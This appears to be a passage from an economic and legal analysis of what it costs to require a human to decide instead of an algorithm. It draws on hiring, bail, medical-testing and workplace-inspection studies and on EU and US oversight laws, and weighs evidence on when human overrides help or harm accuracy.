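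An analyst could use the 40% rule to convert the extra productivity into dollars. On a salary of $150,000, 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations would be worth $12,000 to $24,000 a year per engineer. But lines of code are only a proxy for an engineer's value, since a good engineer sometimes solves a problem with very few of them. Colleagues at this company reviewed all new code, which makes the measure more credible but still not equivalent to revenue.

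The experiment also directly tests only one kind of mistake, rejecting good candidates before the interview, because the algorithm could add people to the interview list but couldn't remove anyone recruiters had chosen. People still interviewed every candidate before the company made an offer, so a law requiring a human to make the final hiring decision would have allowed this arrangement.

The algorithm succeeded partly because the recruiters were inconsistent. If they had always rejected applicants from less prestigious colleges, it would have had no evidence that such people could pass the interview. Cowgill found the largest gains among unconventional candidates whom recruiters had usually, but not always, turned away. If a company handed all its screening to an algorithm, these accidental experiments would stop. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) therefore designed a résumé-screening algorithm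 that deliberately favours some candidates the employer knows little about, so that it keeps learning.

### Newer trials of interviews

Two recent trials used AI in the interview itself. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group, so the trial shows that AI can collect useful information for them but did not test whether AI would make better decisions.

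Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, come closer to comparing human and algorithmic deciders. They had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. About a year later, they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn to see whether they had found work with any employer. They therefore had outcomes even for applicants whom a particular recruiter would have rejected.

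| Change in the chance of each outcome, per standard deviation of score | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Found a new job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Went from unemployed to employed | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Held a senior job | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

When the researchers used both scores together to predict who found a new job or role, the recruiter's score added almost nothing. But neither score predicted much. The AI score explained 2% of the variation in this outcome and the recruiter's score 0.6%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08. An employer can't use these correlations as validities in the utility formula, because they measure how well the scores predict finding a job rather than doing it well.

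The AI's advantage could also be partly self-fulfilling. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, according to Avery and colleagues. If other employers used it to screen the same applicants, people with the qualities it scores highly would get more jobs whether or not they were better workers.

The utility formula assumes that the applicants stay the same when the method changes, but in this trial they didn't. About 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview and 68% when they were invited to a live online one, compared with 40% when they had to record answers alone. Highly qualified applicants also dropped out. If the example company switched from live to recorded interviews, its 500 applicants might shrink to about 295. To fill 100 jobs, it would have to take the top 34% instead of the top 20%, and z̄ would fall from 1.4 to about 1.08. The new method would then need a validity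 about 30% higher to break even. Most of this loss comes from the recording, since telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them reduced completion by only about three points, which could be chance.

### When one employer's gain is another's loss

All of these calculations take the employer's point of view. Cowgill, for example, counts the output of applicants who go to work elsewhere as zero. That is right for the company but not for society, because rejected applicants usually find other jobs and the people hired would usually have worked elsewhere.

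Suppose a better test leads a company to hire Ana instead of Ben, and Ben takes the job that Ana would have had elsewhere. The gain in total output is Ana's advantage over Ben in this job minus her advantage over him in the other one:

| | Ana's advantage here | Ana's advantage elsewhere | Gain to the company | Gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is equally superior in both jobs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
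| Her skills matter more here | $10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Her skills matter more elsewhere | $10,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | −$15,000 |

The utility formula gives the same result for the company in all three rows. In the last row, the other employer would have reason to outbid the company for Ana only if it could also tell how good she was.

Hiring one candidate over another transfers pay between them. Suppose Ana gets a job instead of Ben, and it pays $8,000 more than the one he takes. He loses the $8,000 she gains and any time he spends searching, but not his entire salary. Some of the earnings that defendants lose through detention may also go to whoever fills their jobs. Who receives the money still matters for welfare, since $8,000 usually does more for someone who has less. Switching from recruiters to an AI can also shift pay between groups. In the trial by Avery and colleagues,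 men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter of candidates but 48% of the AI's.

Better selection raises total output when people are good at different things, because a test then moves each of them towards work that suits them. It also raises output when ability matters more in some jobs than in others, since a slightly better surgeon may do more good than a slightly better clerk. Longer stays can save training that would otherwise be wasted, as in the call centre example, unless the people who leave quickly go on to do the same at another firm. Filling a job that would have stayed vacant adds output if the new worker was unemployed or doing something less productive.

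Cowgill's results suggest a gain of this last kind. The company hired everyone who met its standard, so the extra engineers didn't take places from other applicants. They were also 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers when negotiating their salaries, which suggests other employers had overlooked them too. Some of the company's gain may still have come from paying them less than it would have paid people with more offers.

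### A national figure

In 1982, Hunter and Schmidt estimated that using ability tests to select workers could raise American productivity by between $13 billion and $153 billion a year. A year later, Hunter estimated that employers who hired through the US Employment Service, a public job-matching agency, could gain $79.36 billion a year.

That last figure looks more precise than it is, because it depends on every doubtful term in the formula. Any estimate that uses a validity of 0.51 shrinks by two fifths if the true value is 0.31, and halving S then halves the result. The 1982 estimate varies twelvefold depending on the assumptions.

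A more basic objection is that employers can't all hire above-average applicants. If every applicant ends up in some job, the people hired have the same average score as all applicants, so z̄ and the gain in the utility formula are both zero. A national gain has to come from matching people to jobs better, reducing turnover or bringing more people into work. Adding up each company's savings, calculated as if it alone had the test, doesn't measure any of these.

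### Injuries that nobody else suffers

Displacement is less of a problem when the benefit is safety, because preventing an injury in one factory doesn't usually cause one in another. Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a programme of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that assigned some workplace inspections at random. Each inspection carried out over roughly a decade in the 2000s prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries in the next five years, a 9% reduction.

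The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where they predicted an inspection would have the largest effect. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. They valued the improvement at up to $850 million over the decade.

In the school example, counselling helped the students at greatest risk of dropping out least, so ranking by risk did harm. For OSHA's inspections, risk was a good guide to where help would work. If an inspection cuts injuries by about 9% everywhere, it prevents 0.9 injuries at a workplace that would have had 10 and 5.4 at one that would have had 60, so ranking workplaces by risk also ranks them by benefit. Random inspections made it possible to check this. OSHA was already choosing from a list of workplaces with high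 injury rates, so the gain would have come from replacing one rule with a better one and isn't a measure of poor human judgment.

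## What would change if a human did not have to decide?

OSHA could target its inspections better without changing who has the final say, because its officials can adopt a new ranking of workplaces themselves. Courts, hospitals and employers could get some of their estimated gains in the same way. A legal requirement that a human decide causes only the losses that would disappear if the law let an algorithm decide.

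The welfare cost of a mandate is the difference between outcomes under the rule and outcomes under whatever would replace it:

cost of the mandate = s × (cost per decision when a person decides − cost per decision when the algorithm decides alone).

Here, s is the share of decisions that institutions would hand to the algorithm if they could. Both costs include errors and staff time, and the person has whatever algorithmic advice people use in practice.

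Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that supplies real figures for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds:

| Accuracy | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| AI's lead over the person alone | 18 points | −8 points |
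| Cost of a mandate, if the AI would otherwise decide | 4 points | −17 points |
| Cost of a mandate, if a person would decide anyway | 0 | 0 |

Without the requirement that a human decide, accuracy would rise by 4 points on the reviews and fall by 17 points on the birds. The 18-point gap between the AI and an unaided person on the reviews therefore overstates the loss from the requirement.

The last row applies to any institution that would keep a person in charge regardless of the law, such as a hospital whose patients insist on a doctor. If only a quarter of review sites would let the AI decide, the average cost falls from 4 points to 1. But the institutions that would switch may not be typical. Some would have unusually good algorithms. Others would mainly want to save on salaries, and repeal could make the decisions at those institutions worse.

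### What four rules require

"Human oversight" can mean making a decision, reviewing one or having the power to stop a system. Baum and Laux (2026) say in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the usual terms blur these roles. They distinguish constitutive involvement, where a person helps make the decision, from corrective involvement, where a person can step in and change it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. The institution must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. The default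 is therefore a human decision, which the exceptions can replace with an automated decision that a person reviews on request.

The law is less clear about how much the person has to contribute. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Britain's replacement for Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Under either test, a decision might still count as automated if an official signs whatever the software produces.

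The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The wider GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene when a high-risk AI system is used. Except for some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, it doesn't require anyone to approve each output. Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. *Judicial involvement in human oversight of high-risk decision support systems* explains that institutions using these systems must appoint overseers with the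 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform required judges to consider an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. It recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but left the decision with the judge.

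California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

| Rule | What a person must do | Can software decide alone? |
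|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide, or review on request under an exception | Under an exception |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to intervene | Yes, unless another law forbids it |
| Kentucky's bail reform | Decide, after considering the prediction | No |
| California's insurance law | Decide any refusal, delay or change | It may not refuse, delay or change care |

Repealing Article 14 wouldn't transfer any decision from a person to a machine, so the accuracy gap between them is a poor measure of the article's welfare cost. In California, the required clinician can overturn a wrongful refusal but doesn't have to be involved in correcting wrongful approvals. If insurers automate approvals, any errors that clinicians add will mostly lead insurers to pay for too much care.

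Of the 41 policies that Green collected, 20 take the least demanding of the three approaches he found, restricting only decisions made "solely" by automated means.

### What judges do with a recommendation

Kentucky's reform shows how much a recommendation can affect decisions even when the judge has the final say. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. Judges could already see the risk levels before the reform, but after it, lenient decisions rose by 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases relative to the high-risk ones.

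Part of that increase arose because the reform also required judges to look at a score that some had ignored. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. The size of the jump in judges' decisions there suggested that they had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases gave the estimate of 30–40% for marginal cases.

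A simpler check supports this. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so the score gave judges no information they couldn't see for themselves. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

The people who wrote Kentucky's recommendations had a large influence on bail, although the law gave them no power to decide a case. A county with a bad recommendation table might get much of the benefit of automation by rewriting the table. An estimate of the cost of requiring a human to decide should assume the best advice people would realistically have, which may be better than the advice they have now.

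Virginia's judges were harder to influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a risk score that the state introduced in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The score was meant to identify the lowest-risk 25% of those facing jail or prison, and a checkbox on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment for them. Judges gave alternative punishments to 44% of the people with this recommendation and 16% of those without it.

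The recommendation made defendants who scored just low enough to receive it 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and shortened their sentences by about 23%. But sentences rose for people with higher scores, so total incarceration didn't change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the score less over time, and one judge dismissed it when speaking to other researchers.

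Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score with machine learning to test whether judges departed from the first because they knew more about risk. Age helped to explain which recommendations judges rejected, but the second score didn't. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence.

Young people reoffend more, so a judge who wanted only to prevent crime would be stricter with them. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. An analysis that counts only crime omits this payoff, and some of the judges' apparent prediction errors were probably deliberate choices.

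Stevenson and Doleac simulated a court that always followed the score. Incarceration of under-23s would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants, rather than the 4 points it rose when judges used their discretion. In the version published in 2024, they add that always following the score would have reduced incarceration overall. Judges' discretion therefore kept more people in jail but spared many young ones. Whether that was a net loss depends on how much worse it is to jail a 20-year-old than an older person who poses the same risk, and on any change in crime, which the researchers didn't simulate.

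### How overrides set the cost

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, split the losses of a person who uses an algorithm into the loss if the person followed every recommendation and the loss, or saving, from the person's departures. If the same recommendations would take effect automatically without the requirement that a person decide, the second part is the cost of that requirement, apart from staff time.

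For yes-or-no decisions, this cost is easy to calculate. Every override either corrects an error or creates one. If people override a share o of decisions, and a share q of those overrides are right, the mandate adds

o × (1 − 2q)

errors per decision. Suppose an algorithm gets 15% of 10,000 cases wrong:

| Extra errors due to overrides | 15% right | 30% right | 50% right | 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
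| 500 overrides | 350 | 200 | 0 | −100 |
| 1,000 overrides | 700 | 400 | 0 | −200 |
| 2,000 overrides | 1,400 | 800 | 0 | −400 |

Someone who overrode the algorithm at random would be right 15% of the time. People are right in 30% of their overrides, so they are twice as good as chance at finding the algorithm's mistakes, but they still do harm because fewer than half of their overrides are right. The better the algorithm, the harder it is to reach 50%, since fewer of its decisions are wrong.

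The 50% standard assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly detaining someone is r times as bad as wrongly releasing them. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release then needs a chance of being right above r / (1 + r), while a judge who releases someone the algorithm would detain needs a chance above 1 / (1 + r). If r is 0.2, these thresholds are 17% and 83%. A single override rate can therefore hide overrides that help in one direction and do harm in the other.

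The two tasks in the experiment show how much the quality of overrides can vary. If both tasks were yes-or-no choices and people rejected the AI's answer in 20% of cases, the results would imply that about 40% of overrides were right for the hotel reviews and more than 90% for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

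Their wider results fit this explanation. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and in over 95% of the human–AI systems a person made the final decision. The combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

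The larger shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI, 0.35, comes from almost entirely different studies. It is based on 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without eight outliers. Both analyses also identify the better performer after seeing the results, which favours whichever one was lucky. An institution has to choose in advance and will sometimes choose wrongly, so it wouldn't gain the full amount by removing the weaker partner.

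More direct evidence on overrides is discouraging. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which confidence was low, with suggestions from an AI model. They adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 29% of the time. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can recognize that a suggestion is wrong and still not know which answer is right.

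People may also miss the errors that matter most. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 university students predicted other people's scores in a maths test and could adjust the estimates they received. The students adjusted estimates with large errors less often than ones with small errors, and by smaller amounts. Overall, their adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the loss could have been due to chance when the estimates came from an algorithm.

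Better design can improve these results without changing who decides. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different kinds of advice. The best version was designed on the assumption that people would follow advice selectively, and was meant to change their decisions only where they were unsure. People who used it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. With that tool, requiring a human to decide would have a negative welfare cost. In a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, the assisted person did best in 16 of 53 studies.

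### Fewer algorithms or fewer overrides

Green and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich both think that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions.

Green argues that oversight rules have two flaws. People can't reliably do what the rules require, such as catching errors and bias, and the rules give governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who was supposed to be watching.

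He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it, rather than let algorithms decide alone. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violated basic rights or didn't suit the decision would be rejected, whether or not a person supervised it.

The welfare cost of requiring human oversight depends on what an agency would do without the requirement. Suppose an agency would have rejected a bad algorithm but adopts it because the law requires human oversight. The mandate should then be compared with officials deciding alone. If officials make 1,500 errors alone and 1,800 with the algorithm, the mandate has added 300 errors, even if the algorithm alone would have made 2,500.

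Requiring human oversight could reduce errors by persuading people to use a good algorithm that they would otherwise refuse, even if some of their adjustments are mistakes. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, students who had to accept advice unchanged preferred to get it from an algorithm rather than an equally accurate person 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this share by 7 percentage points.

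In a February talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues for committing in advance to defer to AI. His main premise is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they feel confident when they shouldn't and follow the AI least when its advice would help most. He argues that a decision-maker who knows this should remove the temptation beforehand, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If decision-makers won't do so, Himmelreich argues, others may do it for them.

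The argument is strongest where someone has already shown that the AI does better alone, as with the hotel reviews. The same commitment would have lowered accuracy by 17 points for the birds. People can't tell the two situations apart just by feeling unsure of their judgment, and experience may not be enough either, since a doctor often never finds out whether an override was right. Himmelreich limits his claim to "some situations", and identifying them requires much the same evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

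*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that people should generally defer to a reliable AI but be ready to step in when there is evidence that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. This works only if the evidence does not come from the confidence that Himmelreich distrusts. For example, a doctor might override software that reads scans because the patient has a kind of implant it was not trained on, but not because its answer seems odd.

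### What a person might still add

One reply to Himmelreich is that averages hide skilled people. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. A rule that made every judge defer would lose the benefit of those overrides. A court could instead let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, but it would need many cases to tell skill from luck, and new judges would have no record.

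People and algorithms also make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases, not real patients. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because some of their errors cancelled out. This is weaker support for a typical mandate, in which one person reviews an answer the machine has already given, because seeing that answer first can lead the person to repeat the machine's mistakes.

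An algorithm's errors can do more harm than a person's even when they are equally common. Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. The chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000 if they make their mistakes independently, but 1 in 10 if they all follow the same algorithm. Recruiters share prejudices, so the real difference would be smaller, but an accuracy comparison leaves it out. Human review reduces this harm only if the recruiters depart from the algorithm in different ways.

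An algorithm can also drift, becoming less accurate as patients, equipment or crime patterns change. Researchers can measure the decline by testing the model on new data. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes tests of deployed medical models. Such tests show whether a model has become less reliable, but not whether the doctors using it would notice.

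The most important reply may be that a person can stop a system that has gone badly wrong. The studies of overrides say little about this because they test ordinary mistakes, not rare failures of a whole system. Its value can be written as

yearly chance of a serious fault × extra errors per month × months sooner that people stop it.

In the table, the mandate with 1,000 overrides a year, 30% of them right, adds 400 errors a year. Reviewers could make up for these errors by stopping a fault early. If a fault would add 400 errors a month and has a 5% chance of occurring each year, they would have to stop it 20 months sooner than anyone else would. With a 20% chance, five months would be enough. None of the studies described here measures how common such faults are or how much sooner a reviewer would catch them, so this benefit could be negligible or could outweigh all the added errors.

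A human overseer's ability to catch errors could also shrink over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people need practice to stay competent, and the AI now does much of the work that used to provide it. A doctor who has approved thousands of correct readings may no longer recognise a wrong one. The legal scholar whom Leiden University (2026) interviewed about Article 14 therefore argues that a human overseer shouldn't be the only safeguard.

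People may be able to stop a faulty system without making every decision, as long as they have the power to intervene and someone monitors the results. For example, a hospital could let software read most low-risk scans but have doctors read a random sample without seeing its output, then follow up the patients. The doctors would keep up their skills, and the hospital would find out whether the software was still better than they were.

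## Can the estimates be added into a total?

Nobody has yet produced a credible national figure for the cost of human authority mandates. The closest attempt is by Ludwig and colleagues, who compared algorithms for bail, heart tests, safety inspections and college placement on a single scale, the marginal value of public funds. This is the benefit of a policy to the people it affects, divided by its net cost to the government:

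value = benefit to the people affected / (government spending − government savings).

The values of the four algorithms can't be added because all four are infinite. Economists assign an infinite value to any policy that benefits people and saves the government more than it spends, so a tool that saves $1 more than it costs gets the same value as one that saves $30 million more. Of the 130 policies that Ludwig and colleagues used for comparison, 19 also had an infinite value. A total has to be calculated from the underlying dollar figures.

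### New York's $34.5 million

For bail in New York City, the calculation has six steps:

1. The city has about 20,000 arraignments a year (first court hearings) in which a judge can still set bail. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges release half of these defendants and detain the other 10,000.
2. In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could detain about 40% fewer people without more missed court dates. That would mean 4,000 fewer detentions.
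3. Judges would only see the algorithm's advice, so Ludwig and colleagues assume that they would achieve a quarter of this, or 1,000 fewer detentions.
4. The average stay in the city's Rikers Island jail is 115 days, at about $1,500 a day. The city still has to pay for guards and buildings when a bed is empty, so it saves only about 20% of that cost. This comes to $34,500 a stay, or $34.5 million in all.
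5. Each person spared jail gains $3,200, made up of $2,200 for freedom and $1,000 in higher earnings. The total is $3.2 million.
6. News reports put the cost of building and deploying the tool at $2.7 million. Ludwig and colleagues raise this to $4 million and assume that the city has to rebuild the tool every year.

The city and the defendants therefore come out $33.7 million ahead each year, before counting any benefit to the public.

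The conclusion that the tool pays for itself is fairly robust. The city recovers its $4 million once 116 people avoid an average stay, or if it saves 2.3% of the average cost of a day in jail instead of 20%. The assumption that the tool is rebuilt every year is also cautious, since the city deployed it in 2019 and was still using it in early 2024.

The length of stay matters more. If the people spared jail would have stayed only 10 days on average, 1,000 fewer detentions would save $3 million, which is less than the tool costs in a year. The value would be infinite again if the tool lasted five years.

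The 40% may not apply to today's cases either, because it comes from 2008 to 2013, when judges jailed about a quarter of a much larger group of defendants. As a check, Ludwig and colleagues compared the city's new tool with the one it replaced. On recent data, the old tool would recommend release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white ones, and the new tool for 84% of both. They argue that after such a large change in the advice, it is reasonable to expect judges to release 5% more of all defendants, again 1,000 people. The formal evaluation was still in progress when they wrote.

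### What New York's figures imply for a mandate

The $34.5 million is the value of the algorithm's advice, which judges can use even under a human authority mandate. Ludwig and colleagues don't estimate the cost of requiring a judge to decide, but their assumptions imply one. If the algorithm alone would prevent 4,000 detentions and judges who see its advice prevent 1,000, the mandate results in 3,000 more detentions. Preventing each one is worth $37,700 to the city and the defendant together, so the mandate costs $113 million a year. This total excludes the cost of building the tool because the city pays it either way.

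The calculation uses the best estimate of the algorithm's advantage. In Kleinberg and colleagues' worst case, the printed reduction in detention is 18.5%, but the reduction calculated from the printed rates is only 11%. The table repeats the calculation with each figure and with different assumptions about judges.

| Yearly cost of the mandate, if judges with advice achieve | None of the gain | A quarter | Three quarters |
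|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (4,000 fewer detentions if the algorithm decides) | $151 million | $113 million | $38 million |
| Worst case, printed percentage (1,850 fewer) | $70 million | $52 million | $17 million |
| Worst case, printed rates (1,100 fewer) | $41 million | $31 million | $10 million |

The highest figure is about 15 times the lowest, and the table covers only one decision in one city.

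Ludwig and colleagues describe the one-quarter assumption as conservative, and for their purpose it is, because it lowers the estimated value of giving judges the tool. But it raises the estimated cost of a mandate, because the less judges gain from advice, the more a court could gain by letting the algorithm decide. An analyst who treats the assumption as conservative when estimating the cost of the mandate will therefore overstate that cost.

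The evidence doesn't settle which column is right. Ludwig and colleagues cite Albright's finding that recommendations in Kentucky raised release rates by 15 percentage points. In New York's 20,000 cases, the same increase would mean 3,000 fewer detentions. If judges released the right people, that would be three quarters of the gain. Ludwig and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Kentucky's judges followed a tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits, which supports the first column. If judges with advice did better than the algorithm alone, as some people in the override experiments did, the cost would be negative.

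Over 90% of each figure in the table is savings to the jail budget. Only $2,200 of the $37,700 is the value of freedom, based on the low amount that defendants would pay for it. If 30 days in jail are instead as bad as an aggravated assault, as in Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the value of freedom for 115 days rises to about $190,000, and the $113 million becomes $676 million. The $1,000 in earnings is based on an imprecise estimate by Dobbie and colleagues.

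### Three gains that mostly aren't the cost of a mandate

The paper's largest figure is for heart tests. Doctors order 50,838 stress tests and 34,318 cardiac catheterisations a month for Medicare patients. Ludwig and colleagues calculate that 17,640 of the stress tests and 11,908 of the catheterisations could be eliminated. At $4,000 per stress test and $28,000 per catheterisation, this would save Medicare about $4.8 billion a year.

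That saving combines the effects of two changes. The algorithm ranks patients' risk better than doctors do, and the calculation applies a stricter standard, under which a test has to gain a year of life for no more than $150,000. Medicare could adopt a stricter standard while leaving doctors to rank their own patients. It could also use the better ranking to improve patients' health with the same number of tests, which would save nothing on testing. Perdomo draws this distinction between predicting better and changing how many people are served. Ludwig and colleagues don't report how much Medicare would save if doctors kept their own ranking but met the stricter standard, and an analyst would need that figure to separate the two effects.

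The $4.8 billion estimate is the saving if every doctor followed the algorithm, and it doesn't account for whether they would. If doctors achieved a quarter of that saving, as the judges are assumed to, the algorithm's advice would save $1.2 billion, and the other $3.6 billion could not be saved while doctors made the decisions. There is no evidence that a quarter is the right share for doctors.

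The $4.8 billion is what Medicare would save each year. Society as a whole would gain less, because a hospital that performs fewer catheterisations loses the fee but still has to pay for the laboratory. Ludwig and colleagues allow for such fixed costs in New York's jails but use the full Medicare fee for catheterisations. If hospitals could cut their own costs by only 20% of the fees, as with the jails, the saving in resources would be about $1 billion a year.

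For safety inspections, the algorithm would replace OSHA's rule for choosing workplaces, not an official's judgment. Ludwig and colleagues value the 15,934 serious injuries it could prevent at $844 million in lost income, and calculate that the government would collect $209 million of this in tax. Adding the two figures would count the tax twice, which wouldn't change an infinite ratio but would inflate a total by about a quarter.

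College placement has the best evidence of the four, a randomised trial at seven colleges. The algorithm used students' academic background to decide who needed remedial courses. It placed more of them directly in college-level courses (2.6 percentage points more in maths and 13.6 in English), and they passed at the same rate as before. On average, each student saved $150 and the government saved $230 per student, while the algorithm cost $140 per student, for a net gain of $240. But the colleges had previously placed students by their score on a single test, so the trial compared the algorithm with another formula instead of with human judgement.

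| Case | Main figure | What the algorithm replaced | Part due to a human authority mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bail | $34.5 million a year | An older tool that advised judges | None, but the same assumptions imply $113 million elsewhere |
| Heart tests | $4.8 billion a year | Doctors' ranking and their standard for testing | Unknown |
| Safety inspections | $844 million over about a decade | A rule based on past injuries | None |
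| College placement | $240 per student | A test score | None |

Ludwig and colleagues don't propose adding these figures up. They chose the examples themselves and say it would be premature to claim that algorithms are better value than other policies on average. In the published version, they say the results don't mean that governments should necessarily expand the use of these tools. They claim that such tools deserve much more research and careful evaluation, and infinite values in four quite different fields are a good argument for that.

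### What a national total would need

For each kind of decision, the yearly cost of a mandate can be written as

N × s × G × (1 − c) − K.

- N is the number of decisions that mandates cover.
- s is the share that institutions would hand to an algorithm if they could.
- G is the average welfare gain per decision if the algorithm decides instead of an unaided person.
- c is the share of that gain that people already achieve with the algorithm's advice.
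- K is the extra cost of running, checking and correcting an algorithm that decides alone, minus the staff time it saves.

A national total would add up the results for every kind of decision, but published studies mostly estimate G, and only for a few kinds of decision in a few places.

Even the number of covered decisions, N, is hard to count. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American bills that require a human in the loop, finds that some bills require a person to decide from the start, while others only require one to be available on request or to hear appeals. A bank that automates a million loan decisions and gets a thousand appeals could therefore have a million covered decisions under one bill and a thousand under another.

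A national total requires G to hold beyond the places that researchers studied. New York's implied $113 million comes to about $5,650 per hearing. Multiplying that by the roughly 10 million arrests that police in the United States make each year gives $57 billion, which is valid only if every arrest leads to a contested bail hearing, every jail costs $1,500 a day and every judge falls as far short as New York's. The Wisconsin trial is evidence against the last assumption, because the algorithm there would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did.

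The net benefit also depends on the size of the jurisdiction. Under the assumptions used for New York, a suburb with 200 bail hearings a year would avert only 10 detentions and save $345,000, far less than the tool's $4 million cost. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that many small suburbs could share one algorithm if it worked equally well in all of them. Some evidence from another field is encouraging, as the best predictors of police misconduct in Chicago were also the best in New York. But Ludwig and colleagues say that researchers know relatively little about how well algorithms transfer across places and years.

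The gap can also shrink over time without any change in the law. As simple statistical tools spread, the realistic alternative to a sophisticated algorithm is increasingly one of those tools rather than an unaided person. In predicting police misconduct, a complex algorithm did only modestly better than a count of an officer's past incidents.

Some effects fall on people who aren't in the data, such as rejected applicants who find other jobs and people whom strict bail might deter. People can also adapt to an algorithm once they know how it works. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the main way to game New York's bail tool is to have a shorter criminal record or a less serious charge, which amounts to deterrence. A lender or a tax office might instead have to keep retraining its algorithm as people adapt, which raises K.

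### How errors build up

The formula multiplies its terms, so their errors multiply too. Suppose a calculation has six terms, and an analyst is 95% sure of each to within a factor of two. If all six estimates are twice their true values, the result is 64 times its true value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the analyst can be 95% sure of the result to within a factor of about 5.5, which is still a roughly thirtyfold range from lowest to highest.

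Errors in different studies' estimates often aren't independent. If judges are good at spotting risks that the data don't record, every study that imputes jailed defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants overstates the algorithm's advantage, and averaging more of these studies doesn't remove the bias.

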